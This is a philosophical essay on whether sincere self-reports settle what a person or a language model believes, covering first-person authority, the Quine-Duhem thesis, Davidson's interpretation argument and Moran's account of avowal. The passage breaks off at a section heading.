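# Whether self-reports can settle what a person or an AI system believes

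## Avowals, beliefs and the assumptions behind a report

People mostly find out what others believe by asking them, and they seldom check the answers in any other way. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked what justifies relying on these answers. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face the same question about language models, computer programs that produce text, including descriptions of their own beliefs and reasoning when users ask for them.

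The passer-by both answers the question and ascribes a belief to herself. *The Basis of First-Person Authority* (Falvey, 2000) discusses a similar exchange, in which someone asks where the library is and hears "I believe the library is two blocks down on the right." This speaker also does both, though "I believe" signals that she does not claim to know where the library is. Because she has committed herself about the library, she cannot sensibly add "but it isn't two blocks down on the right", even though a person can believe that it is and be wrong. The questioner outside the bank probably cares only about the bank, but he has also learned something about the passer-by, or thinks he has.

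### Authority, access and incorrigibility

A self-report is any statement a subject makes about its own states, dispositions or reasoning. An avowal is a first-person, present-tense self-report that the speaker makes without consulting evidence about herself. Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge*, illustrates the difference with a scene from Jane Austen. Emma hears that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley, notices how upset she is by the news, and concludes after a few minutes' thought that he must marry no one but herself. Her conclusion is a self-report but not an avowal, because she reached it by asking what would explain her reaction. One could fairly ask how she knows, and she could have been wrong. The passer-by did not work out what she believes in this way. She could give a reason for thinking the bank is open, such as the time of day, but would hardly know what to say if asked for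 evidence that she *believes* it is open.

First-person authority is hearers' presumption that a speaker's sincere avowal is true unless there is reason to think otherwise. Privileged access is a speaker's way of knowing her own states that outside observers lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides privileged access into two claims, that such knowledge is especially secure and that the subject can get it by a method open to nobody else. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a possible method. He observed that a person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the world rather than her own mind. The passer-by likewise thinks about opening hours, but a bystander who does the same learns nothing about what the passer-by believes. A speaker can also have privileged access without first-person authority. A notorious liar, for example,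 may know his own mind perfectly well even though nobody defers to what he says about it.

Incorrigibility is a much stronger notion, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* warns that some philosophers use the word interchangeably with "infallibility" and "indubitability". Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, separates them. A person is infallible about her states if she cannot be mistaken about them, and her beliefs about them are indubitable if there could be no grounds for doubting them. They are incorrigible if nobody else could ever show that she is mistaken. Alston takes this last idea from A. J. Ayer, who wrote of such a speaker, "He may not be infallible, but still his word is sovereign." A tennis umpire before video review was in roughly that position. Richard Rorty tied the notion to actual practice. As Tortoreto (2024) explains in *Privileged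 Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, Rorty defined a belief as incorrigible when there is no accepted procedure for overruling it. Presumably a report could lose that status if people came to accept such a procedure.

Rorty called reports of thoughts and sensations incorrigible but reports of belief only almost incorrigible, as *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory* notes. Even reports of sensation can be disputed. Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose interrogators press a hot iron to his back nineteen times and then, without warning, an ice cube. The spy expects pain and may well think for a moment that he feels it. The case against incorrigibility is easier to make for beliefs, because self-deception is familiar. Some philosophers hold that taking oneself to believe something can amount to believing it, which would leave little room for error. The more usual position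 is Wright's, that avowals of belief have a weak authority, which justifies the hearer in accepting them but doesn't guarantee their truth.

### Three accounts of belief

How much the passer-by's "yes" can show depends partly on what a belief is. Many philosophers, most famously Jerry Fodor, hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind and available for reasoning and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it during a video about molluscs. On this account, a report results from retrieving the representation, so a "yes" can show that it was stored and accessible. A "no" shows less, since retrieval can fail while the representation remains stored. The account can also imply that honest people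 are wrong about their own beliefs in surprising ways. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes Eric Mandelbaum's view that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" stores that content and so believes it, even while rejecting it as absurd and believing the opposite. If so, that person's sincere statement "I don't believe that dogs are made of paper" would be false.

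Schwitzgebel defends a rival account, dispositionalism. On this view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to go there when one wants a beer, to say "yes" when asked, to feel surprise at an empty shelf, and so on, whatever the internal mechanism. Saying "yes" is then a small part of believing, and a person may say it without having the other dispositions. A person may also believe something without saying it. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong had every reason to keep quiet, and most dispositionalists now count private disapproval and silent speech among the relevant dispositions because of such cases. A person can also fit the pattern only partly. Schwitzgebel once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend. Later he could only have picked it out from alternatives, then less and less reliably, and finally not at all, and the belief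 did not disappear at any single moment. During the middle years, a plain yes or no to whether he believed it would have misdescribed him. He warns psychologists that a questionnaire captures what people say and may miss how they live.

Interpretationists also look to patterns, but to patterns as an observer would make sense of them. For Daniel Dennett, a system believes whatever we must attribute to it to predict its behaviour simply and fairly accurately, assuming it acts rationally. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains all of it. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs by the same standard. Donald Davidson starts from an interpreter who must work out a speaker's unknown language and her beliefs together. For interpretationists, a report is one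 more piece of behaviour to interpret. It is often very useful, since Heddy might board up her windows for fear of burglars, but that fear wouldn't explain her saying "there's a storm on the way". Other behaviour can still outweigh the report. Where two interpretations fit everything equally well, Dennett and Davidson both allow that there may be no fact about which is correct, in which case there is nothing for the speaker's report to be right about.

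These three views lead to different verdicts when words and actions conflict. Yet their defenders can all agree on the rough generalisation that someone who believes that *p* will typically say so in circumstances that favour sincere speech. The difficulty is specifying what counts as "typically" and which circumstances favour sincere speech.

### The Quine-Duhem thesis

The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed a similar trouble in physics at the beginning of the twentieth century. A physicist who tests a hypothesis cannot derive a prediction from it alone. She also needs assumptions about her instruments, about background conditions and about other parts of physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. Put as a schema, with *H* for the hypothesis, *A1* to *An* for the auxiliary assumptions and *O* for the predicted observation, it runs:

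> If *H* and *A1*, *A2*, …, *An* are all true, then *O*.
>
> *O* is false.
>
> Therefore at least one of *H*, *A1*, *A2*, …, *An* is false.

The argument does not show which hypothesis is false. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, adds that some hypotheses do not face this difficulty. Enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, but they would not refute Newton's laws, which are the standard example of the difficulty. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and worked out where an eighth would have to be. Observers found Neptune in 1846, less than a degree from the predicted place. Le Verrier then tried the same approach with Mercury, whose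 closest point to the Sun was shifting slightly too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc per century on Simon Newcomb's later figure. He proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which he called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave a value of about 43 seconds, within Newcomb's margin of error, and this time scientists had to give up Newton's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses these two cases to show that scientists cannot know in advance which hypothesis in a group to give up.

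Some choices are still better than others. Verhaegh stresses in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine's claim is only about logic and leaves room for other kinds of reason. In an example he takes from Elliott Sober, a woman who doubts the result of her pregnancy test may reasonably suspect a false positive or a false negative, but she should not conclude from this one result that the test is unreliable in general. She would need a different experiment to find that out. Adolf Grünbaum adds the constraint that anyone who rescues *H* by dropping an assumption needs a replacement that, together with *H*, leads to what actually happened, as the assumption of an eighth planet did for Uranus.

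The schema also makes prediction look stricter than it usually is. Morrison points out in *Evidential Holism* that most Bayesians, who treat evidence in terms of probability, think hypotheses make observations more or less likely and do not strictly entail them. This is plainly the right way to think about what people say. If someone doesn't say "yes", that is some evidence that they lack the belief or that one of the assumptions is false, and how strongly it counts towards each depends on how likely each already was.

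### Five assumptions behind a self-report

Let *H* be "S believes *p*" and let *O* be "S says so when asked". *H* alone implies nothing about what S will say, because the link between belief and words depends on at least five other conditions.

1. S understands the words, both in the question and in the answer. A tourist with little English may say "yes" to the question about the bank out of politeness, with no idea what the question was.
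2. S is sincere, that is, S means to give her real opinion. The Muscovite did not.
3. S has access to the state. Her answer draws on the belief itself, and she is not guessing at it or missing it altogether, as Emma missed her own feelings until Harriet spoke.
4. Nothing other than the belief causes S to say it. Wishful thinking can make a person announce a conviction that she does not have, and so can a leading question or a phrase she has repeated for years.
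5. S is one stable subject. The one who speaks is the one whose belief is in question, and the belief stays put long enough for the report and the other evidence to concern the same thing.

Assumption 4 is different from sincerity, because a person can try hard to be truthful and still say what she says for the wrong reason. It matters chiefly when a hearer infers the belief from the words. If S would have said "yes" whether or not she believed *p*, her "yes" is no evidence that she believes it, even if she does. Assumption 5 matters for people like the man Schwitzgebel mentions, who would say that a road runs north-south if asked in one way and east-west if asked in another. Asking can also affect what a person believes. If the passer-by had never thought about the bank, she may have formed her opinion while working out the answer, and her report, though true by the time she gives it, doesn't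 show what she believed a minute earlier.

Trusting a report of a belief requires more assumptions than trusting a report of a pain. According to Wright, when someone says "I have a headache", a hearer can doubt only whether she is sincere and whether she understands the words (assumptions 1 and 2). Someone reporting a belief may also be self-deceived or confused, so the hearer needs assumptions 3 and 4 as well.

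Wright also says that an avowal of belief justifies the hearer without any empirical assumptions, which seems to contradict the whole list. Falvey adds that the hearer does not normally infer what the speaker thinks from an avowal, because she has simply told him. Both are right about ordinary conversation. Nobody outside a bank first checks that the passer-by speaks English and is honest. But if any of the five assumptions failed, the speaker's words would no longer be tied to her beliefs, and people need to argue about the assumptions only when something else they know counts against the report. Whether this dependence weakens first-person authority is a separate question. According to Wright, we can discover that a man has poor colour vision and stop trusting him about colours, but we cannot suppose that he is sincere, competent with the words and yet chronically wrong about what he believes,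 hopes and intends, and still regard him as having beliefs, hopes and intentions. On that view, assumption 3 can fail on particular occasions but not generally, at least for a subject whom everyone already counts as a believer.

### Language models

Nobody can take that for granted with a language model. It is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetical operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. At each point in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. At this stage it will continue almost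 any kind of document. Developers then fine-tune it to behave like an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that score well on automatic checks.

Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Researchers who have the model can record or alter any activation, and no one has that degree of access to a person's brain. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The model produces both token by token, and it can use the chain of thought when producing later tokens. The chain of thought may not correctly describe the computation behind the answer, so researchers have to check whether it does.

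A defender of stored representations would look for a model's beliefs in its weights and activations, while a dispositionalist would test whether it acts on what it says across many questions and tasks. On either view, assumption 4 is open to doubt. A model trained on countless human sentences that begin "I believe" will produce more of them whether or not it has any state that counts as a belief, and its developers may have trained it to describe itself in a particular way. Assumption 5 is also hard to apply, because the same weights can run thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each, so it is not obvious which of these is S.

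## A speaker says that Wagner died happy: why an interpreter presumes self-knowledge

If nobody can be chronically wrong about what he believes, as Wright holds, there should be a reason. In "First Person Authority" (1984, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001), Davidson looks for it in what a hearer has to do to understand a speaker at all. Philosophers before him had mostly pointed out that people don't normally use evidence when they say what they believe. Davidson agrees but thinks this explains nothing, since claims made without evidence are not usually more trustworthy than claims made with it. He also objects to A. J. Ayer's comparison of the speaker to an eyewitness. We stop listening to an eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted, but a person keeps a special authority about his own beliefs even after others have shown him to be wrong about one of them.

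### From the sentence to the belief

Davidson's example is "I believe Wagner died happy", which he soon shortens to "Wagner died happy". He gives speaker and hearer the same knowledge to begin with, so as not to assume the difference he wants to explain:

The speaker and the hearer both know that the speaker accepts the sentence "Wagner died happy" as true, and both know that he knows what he means by it. Anyone who knows that a speaker accepts a sentence as true, and knows what he means by it, knows which belief it expresses. So the speaker knows what he believes, while the hearer may not.

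The hearer knows that the speaker knows what he means, but can still misunderstand him. He may take "Wagner" to mean the composer when the speaker is talking about a dog.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. To defend it, Davidson imagines two people with unrelated languages, left alone to learn to communicate. The hearer can observe only the speaker's sounds, his other actions and what is going on around them, and must work out from these what the speaker believes and what his words mean. Suppose the speaker makes a certain sound whenever it rains. The hearer could take it to mean that it is raining and credit him with a true belief, or take it to mean that it is snowing and credit him with a false one. Knowing either the belief or the meaning would help him work out the other, but he starts with neither. Davidson's general solution, known as the principle of charity, is to assume that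 the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, interpret his words on that basis, and correct the interpretation as more evidence comes in.

The speaker, too, must apply his sounds consistently to things he thinks the hearer can notice. Unless he manages this at least partly, the hearer has nothing to interpret. When he succeeds, his words generally mean what he intends, because nobody else speaks this language, so he has no outside standard to violate. The hearer therefore cannot conclude both that the speaker makes good sense and that he is generally wrong about what he means. That is why Davidson calls the presumption of self-knowledge unavoidable. The speaker cannot in general wonder what he means. The best he can do is say that his utterance of "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy, but the hearer has no guarantee that repeating the speaker's words in this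 way gives their meaning.

But the speaker's knowledge cannot come from that last formula. A student who has never heard of Ras Dashan can correctly say that "Ras Dashan is high" is true if and only if Ras Dashan is high, without understanding the sentence. Unlike the student, the speaker uses the words consistently, so the argument has to rest on the story of the two strangers.

### What the argument leaves out

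The argument explains how a speaker knows the content of his belief much better than it explains how he knows that he has it. Step 1 assumes both people know that the speaker holds the sentence true. Davidson says there must be an asymmetry in this knowledge too, but he cannot use it without arguing in a circle. Yet many familiar mistakes in self-reports are about whether the speaker has the belief. A man who keeps telling his friends that his marriage is happy knows what "happy" means as well as they do, and they doubt only that he believes it. Davidson gives a good reason to think there cannot be a general failure of understanding (assumption 1), but he gives much less support for access (assumption 3).

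Davidson's defenders could extend the argument. If a speaker's yes and no answers had no connection with what he did, a hearer could not use them to work out his language, and interpretation would never start. So most of his sincere answers must fit his other behaviour. This doesn't show that any particular answer is right, and Davidson doesn't claim that it does. He treats beliefs as dispositions that show themselves in many ways over time, and allows that other people's evidence can overturn what a person says about himself. A person can even be wrong about what his own words mean, because their meaning depends partly on the clues he has given his hearers.

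A sceptic could also accept that hearers must presume self-knowledge and still ask whether the presumption is true. Davidson's answer relies on his wider view that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about what someone means and believes. Someone who, like Fodor, thinks beliefs are stored representations need not accept this view, and may see the presumption as a useful working rule that brain science could one day correct.

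### Indeterminacy and the Quine-Duhem thesis

Quine had a more radical worry, that there may be no single correct interpretation for the speaker to know. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist could translate this as "Lo, a rabbit" or as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", and adjust the rest of the dictionary so that either version fits everything the speaker would ever agree or disagree with. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that nothing makes either translation the correct one. He applied the thesis to his own language too. Translating English into the foreign language with one dictionary and back with the other could produce a perverse translation of English into English.

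Simon Blackburn and John Searle objected that Quine's view of meaning abolishes first-person authority, as Hossein Khani recounts in *Quine and First-Person Authority*. Blackburn insists that he knows what he means when he says that rabbits are good to eat, regardless of what an outsider can establish. Searle argues that if Quine were right, there would be no difference for Searle himself between meaning a rabbit and meaning a rabbit stage (a brief slice of a rabbit's history). He finds this absurd and blames Quine's behaviourism, according to which only dispositions to behave determine what words mean.

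Hossein Khani replies that Quine cannot make an exception for the speaker's own language. If Blackburn's words have a determinate meaning for Blackburn, then the foreign speaker's words have one for her, and there is a correct translation even if the linguist can't identify it. Noam Chomsky had read Quine this way, as saying that translators go beyond their evidence just as physicists do. Quine answered that they do, but that in translation there is also no further fact to be right or wrong about. This shows that Blackburn and Searle reject Quine's starting point, but not that they are wrong to reject it. Many people will be surer that they mean rabbits by "rabbit" than that Quine is right about which facts there are.

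The Quine-Duhem thesis makes a much weaker claim than the indeterminacy of translation. Astronomers could not tell from the orbit of Uranus alone which assumption to give up, but there was a fact to discover, the existence of Neptune. Quine thinks there is no such fact in the case of "Gavagai", because even all the physical facts together would not favor either of the two translations. So when a self-report conflicts with other evidence, the Quine-Duhem thesis implies only that it may be hard to tell which assumption is false, whereas indeterminacy would mean that in some cases no one has made a mistake.

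Such cases are probably rarer than the rabbit example suggests. Suppose a woman says there is a rabbit in the hutch but never feeds it. Her words conflict with her behaviour just as much if we take her to be talking about undetached rabbit-parts. This kind of indeterminacy affects how we describe her belief, but not whether her report fits the rest of what she does.

Hossein Khani offers Quine a different account of authority, which he takes from P. F. Strawson and Wittgenstein. Children who learn the words "believe" and "mean" learn to apply them to other people by observation and to themselves without it, and learn to accept what others say about themselves by default. This can be true whatever meanings are. Davidson had already objected that such an account merely describes the asymmetry, and that a word with two such different grounds for its use looks ambiguous. Hossein Khani answers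 the charge of ambiguity persuasively, since a rule can be complicated without giving a word two meanings. The first objection is harder to meet, because his account explains why hearers defer to speakers but not why speakers should usually be right. Davidson wanted to keep both the indeterminacy and the authority, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. If the comparison holds, a speaker can know what he believes even if there are several equally good ways to state it.

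### From a model's answers to its beliefs

Davidson also asked what sort of thing could be a speaker. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), reprinted in the same book, he imagines that lightning destroys him in a swamp and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson holds that it means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts, because it never learned its words in contact with the things they stand for. He adds in a footnote that an artificial object could think, and that Swampman needs only time to acquire the right history.

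A language model's long history with words is mostly with words that other people wrote. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, observes that nobody can ask a simple text chatbot whether the pot is full of water. He thinks we gradually need less caution with the word "belief" as developers add capabilities, such as image input, that bring a system closer to our shared world. If he is right, Davidson's condition does not exclude artificial speakers in principle, and some systems come closer to meeting it than others.

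Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the matter is simpler. They start from what any user can observe, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, which requires intentions and therefore goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They treat these links as evidence, not as definitions of belief or knowledge. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Similarly, they argue, being able to imagine machines that talk without understanding gives us no reason to doubt that real ones understand.

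They also defend the starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, with a success rate they would put at well over 99 percent. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, did not fool people for long. A vice-president who didn't know he was typing to it answered "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. But people built up this record by judging other people, dogs, trees and refrigerators, and until recently nothing without a mind could hold a long conversation. A system that has learned to continue human writing might hold one whether or not it has a mind, just as we would expect to see a man with a knife if the corpse were lying on a film set, whether or not he had killed anyone.

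Cappelen and Dever demand that critics name the feature that models lack and show why it matters. That is fair to ask of people who say only that a model is "autocomplete on steroids". But a good alternative explanation weakens evidence even if no one has yet shown what models lack. *Are language models rational?* (2024) does suggest a missing feature. It grants that models represent the world but argues that not every representation is a belief, because a belief has to be responsive to truth. Cappelen and Dever could cite their own example of ChatGPT admitting its mistake when a user points out that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*. The example would be better evidence if the model also kept its correct answers when users wrongly "corrected" them.

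*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a more cautious version, on which we may attribute beliefs to a model until something defeats the attribution. Failure on an easy task often doesn't defeat it. For example, models have struggled to count the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. Duhem's point applies again here, since the failure may show only that an assumption about the model's input was false.

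If one of these arguments succeeded, it would show that a model believes that Paris is the capital of France. Davidson's reasoning would then make it hard to say that the model has no idea what it means by "Paris". But the argument would not establish step 1, that the model holds true whatever it says, because developers reward answers that people like, and a user can ask the model to play someone who thinks the capital is Lyon.

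### Quasi-beliefs and the identity of the speaker

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to language models. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists like Dennett define belief itself this way, so for them a quasi-belief is already a belief. Everyone else can say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without deciding whether it really believes this.

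Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this only postpones the interesting question. It does, but much research on self-reports can go ahead anyway, because researchers don't need to settle what belief is before comparing what a model says about itself with what it does. The term "quasi-belief" is less useful for explaining the authority of self-reports. If a quasi-belief is whatever best fits the model's behaviour, its self-report is one piece of behaviour among many, and the definition gives no reason to weigh it more heavily than the rest.

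It also matters whose behaviour we are interpreting. Congdon takes four candidates from Chalmers: the abstract model, a piece of hardware running it, a virtual instance and a conversation thread. Chalmers himself chooses a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On his view, this entity can persist even when different machines produce successive replies, and *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates this with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world. Jonathan Birch disagrees because he thinks that processing distributed in this way leaves no continuous mind to identify with the character in the conversation, and that users project one onto it. Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a character can have a mind and stay psychologically continuous even when several instances of a model help simulate it.

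Davidson's interpreter has a practical reason to side with Chalmers here. She needs utterances that fit together, and those in one conversation are more likely to do so than everything a model has written. But if each conversation has its own speaker, then no speaker has contradicted itself when a model produces "I believe *p*" for one user and a denial of *p* for another, and a researcher who tests the first report in a new conversation is testing a different speaker. The researcher could treat the conversations as evidence about one subject only by showing that the relevant disposition is stable across them.

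### Whether a model's words mean anything

All these proposals assume that the model's sentences mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these outputs have no meaning, because words have meaning on a given occasion only if the right intentions lie behind them, and language models lack such intentions. If so, a model that produces "I believe Wagner died happy" has not avowed anything, truly or falsely.

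Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. So her intention, not her audience's reasonable interpretation, decides what "bat" means. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many languages and something about the speaker has to tie her to one of them. On their view, it is enough that a thought containing the concept of the animal explains why Sita says "bat", even if she doesn't think about conventions.

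They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even this. The tokens that a model processes often don't match meaningful units of language. Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, and the same kind of network can learn to process proteins or brain scans. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as a single vector (a list of numbers) whatever the word means in context. But that is true only of the vector the network starts with. As it processes a text, it combines each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, so its activations at "bat" will be different after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket, and the difference affects what it writes next. This looks much like the connection between an internal representation and an output that they count as an implicit intention. They can reply that the numbers could be interpreted in many ways, but Quine would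 say the same of whatever goes on in Sita's head.

Another reply is that a model's words get their meanings from the people whose writing it learned from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Although she knows nothing true about Peano, she has said something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Saul Kripke observed that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. The dispute then returns to whether a model can have that modest intention.

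Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue in the opposite direction. A model can use a new name for a new thing, and it cannot have copied that use from anyone. They say that if a belief or intention is whatever best explains behaviour, such cases are direct evidence that models have both, so anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that they do. This fits Davidson's account, in which an interpreter never establishes a stranger's intentions before working out what his words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for intentions inside the machine before they grant that its words mean anything, but an interpretationist has no reason to accept that order.

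Even if they are right, a model's self-reports could be informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people learn things from meaningless outputs by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly will naturally read "bat" in the answer as the animal, and may learn something new. Similarly, "I believe *p*" might indicate a state of the model, as a thermometer reading indicates a temperature. But we don't presume that instruments are sincere or have self-knowledge, as we do with speakers, so a user would need independent evidence that the words vary with the state.

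## A patient accepts her analyst's finding: avowing a belief versus reporting it

People sometimes need independent evidence about their own beliefs too. The philosopher Richard Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who feels, without knowing it, that another child once betrayed her. Her analyst infers this from what she says and does. She weighs the evidence herself and becomes thoroughly convinced that the analyst is right about her feeling. Yet when she considers whether the other child really betrayed her, she concludes that he didn't, or that she cannot tell.

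The patient can now sincerely say "I believe he betrayed me". On the analyst's couch, this is a report about a particular woman, who happens to be the speaker. If she had instead gone over what the boy did, concluded that it was a betrayal, and said the same words to him years later, she would have been avowing the belief. He could then protest that he had never betrayed her. That protest wouldn't contradict her report on the couch, because she may already agree that he didn't.

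Moran asks whether we should withdraw the analyst's finding that the patient believes the boy betrayed her, given her own verdict that he didn't. Her verdict is only one piece of evidence among many, so he thinks we would need a reason to let it outweigh the rest. Georges Rey suggested a way to keep both by distinguishing two kinds of belief, the "central" ones that drive a person's behaviour and the ones she avows, much as "jade" turned out to cover two kinds of stone. The patient would then have a central belief that the boy betrayed her and an avowed belief that he didn't. Moran objects that this fails to account for her evident conflict with herself, because the two beliefs conflict only if they are beliefs in the same sense. Rey's proposal would also make avowals too hard to refute, because much of the evidence that seems to contradict them would be about central beliefs instead.

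Moran then imagines someone who is perfect at the patient's kind of self-knowledge. She knows her attitudes at once, without inference, and is never wrong, even about thoughts nobody else could detect. He thinks that, despite this privileged access, she could not speak for her beliefs or defend them, because she would be reading her own mind as a telepath might read a stranger's. If the analyst pointed out that there had been no betrayal, she could reply "Quite so" and ask what that had to do with how she felt.

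### Answering by considering the world

Gareth Evans's remark about the third world war describes what the patient is unable to do. He also made a general claim, which *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) quotes in full, that he gets into a position to say whether he believes that *p* by using "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p". Philosophers call this feature of belief transparency, because one looks through the question about the belief to the question about the world. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of the book in which the patient appears, defines an avowal as an answer that a person reaches in this way. On this definition, she must consider the question about the world and consult no evidence about herself. The self-telepath consults no such evidence, but she doesn't consider the boy either, so her statements are not avowals.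 Ordinary statements like "I believe it will rain" meet both conditions.

The two questions can still have different answers. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, but it would be absurd to say. This puzzle is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The patient can sensibly say something similar, "I believe he betrayed me, but he didn't", because she is only reporting the belief.

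Transparency explains how we know our beliefs better than it explains how we know much else in the mind. Cassam (2010) argues in *Knowing What You Believe* that it doesn't explain how we know our passing thoughts. Dorit Bar-On gives the example of someone who looks at a bulldog and judges that there is nothing to fear, but is still very scared of it.

The procedure is puzzling even for beliefs. A person can't use it to find out what anyone else believes, yet it usually gives her the right answer about her own beliefs, and other people accept that answer. Moran, Bar-On and Alex Byrne explain this in quite different ways.

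### Making up one's mind

Moran distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering something that was already there. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?", by coming to a conclusion. Once she has concluded from the traffic that she will be late, she already believes it. So if she may assume that her reasons for and against *p* determine whether she believes *p*, she may answer the question about her belief by considering those reasons. Nobody else can answer it for her in this way, because nobody else's assessment of the traffic settles what she believes.

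Moran is mainly interested in self-knowledge. Parrott, in *Expressing First-Person Authority*, uses the same idea to explain why hearers defer to speakers. On the usual view, we defer to a speaker about her beliefs as we defer to a mechanic about an engine, because she is in the best position to know. Parrott points out that extra evidence affects the two cases differently. If a mechanic says that the timing belt is broken and adds that 90% of Subarus need a new one after 150,000 miles, his customer has more reason to believe him. But if a man says he believes that someone in his department is out to get him, and adds as evidence that his therapist has diagnosed him as paranoid and that he has caught himself watching his colleagues furtively, his hearers will become less willing to take his word about what he believes. Parrott also notes that two mechanics can be equally expert and deserve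 equal deference, whereas a therapist who knew a patient's attitudes as well as the patient did would still deserve less deference about them.

He does not claim that these differences refute the usual view, and they don't. A man who has to cite his therapist has evidently lost his normal way of telling what he believes, so we have good reason to trust him less even if authority is a matter of access. Many people might well defer to a therapist with a long enough record of being right.

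Parrott explains a speaker's authority about her beliefs by comparing her to a baseball umpire, whose judgement makes a pitch a strike even when fans or computers have a better view of it. Similarly, a person's judgement that she ought to believe *p* makes it the case that she believes it. When she says "I believe *p*", she expresses this authority, as a general does when he announces where his troops are. The hearer defers because the truth of what she says depends on something only she can determine. However, the belief comes from her judgement, so a person who merely announces that she believes *p* may be lying.

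Jane Heal objected to Moran's account that factors entirely beyond our control form our minds to a considerable extent, and that we often have no option but to carry on with the beliefs they give us. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran answers that he needs only the modest claim that people can sometimes reason their way to a conclusion. Someone looking around his kitchen can't choose what to believe is there, but he may stop trusting his eyes if he learns that he is in an experiment and that what he seems to see is unreal. Parrott makes the same point about beliefs that nobody ever deliberates about. A man who has never wondered whether he is wearing trousers would immediately stop believing that he is if he noticed that he wasn't. Moran accepts that a person has no special authority about a belief that doesn't respond to reasons in this way. Transparency, authority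 and knowledge without evidence "stand or fall together", and the patient has lost all three for the belief her analyst attributes to her.

This is a good account of what the patient lacks, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to believe her. Before the analysis, she could have considered the boy's conduct and said "I don't believe he betrayed me." She would have been sincere and followed Moran's procedure exactly, but if the analyst is right, she would have been wrong. Nothing in her words or thinking would have shown the error. The idea that her reasons determine her belief is therefore another auxiliary assumption, a version of the assumption that she has access to the state, and other evidence can count against it. Moran makes a similar point when he says that friends who know a man vacillates may ask him to take his inconstancy into account before he announces so confidently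 what he believes.

The assumption could hardly fail in every case. Moran imagines a man who concludes that avoiding the tunnel saves time, and says so, but has to leave open whether he now believes it. If all his conclusions were like this, it would be hard to see what he was doing when he reasoned. Davidson reached a similar limit on how often the assumption can fail by asking what is needed to interpret someone, whereas Moran starts from what a person needs in order to think.

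### Giving voice to a belief

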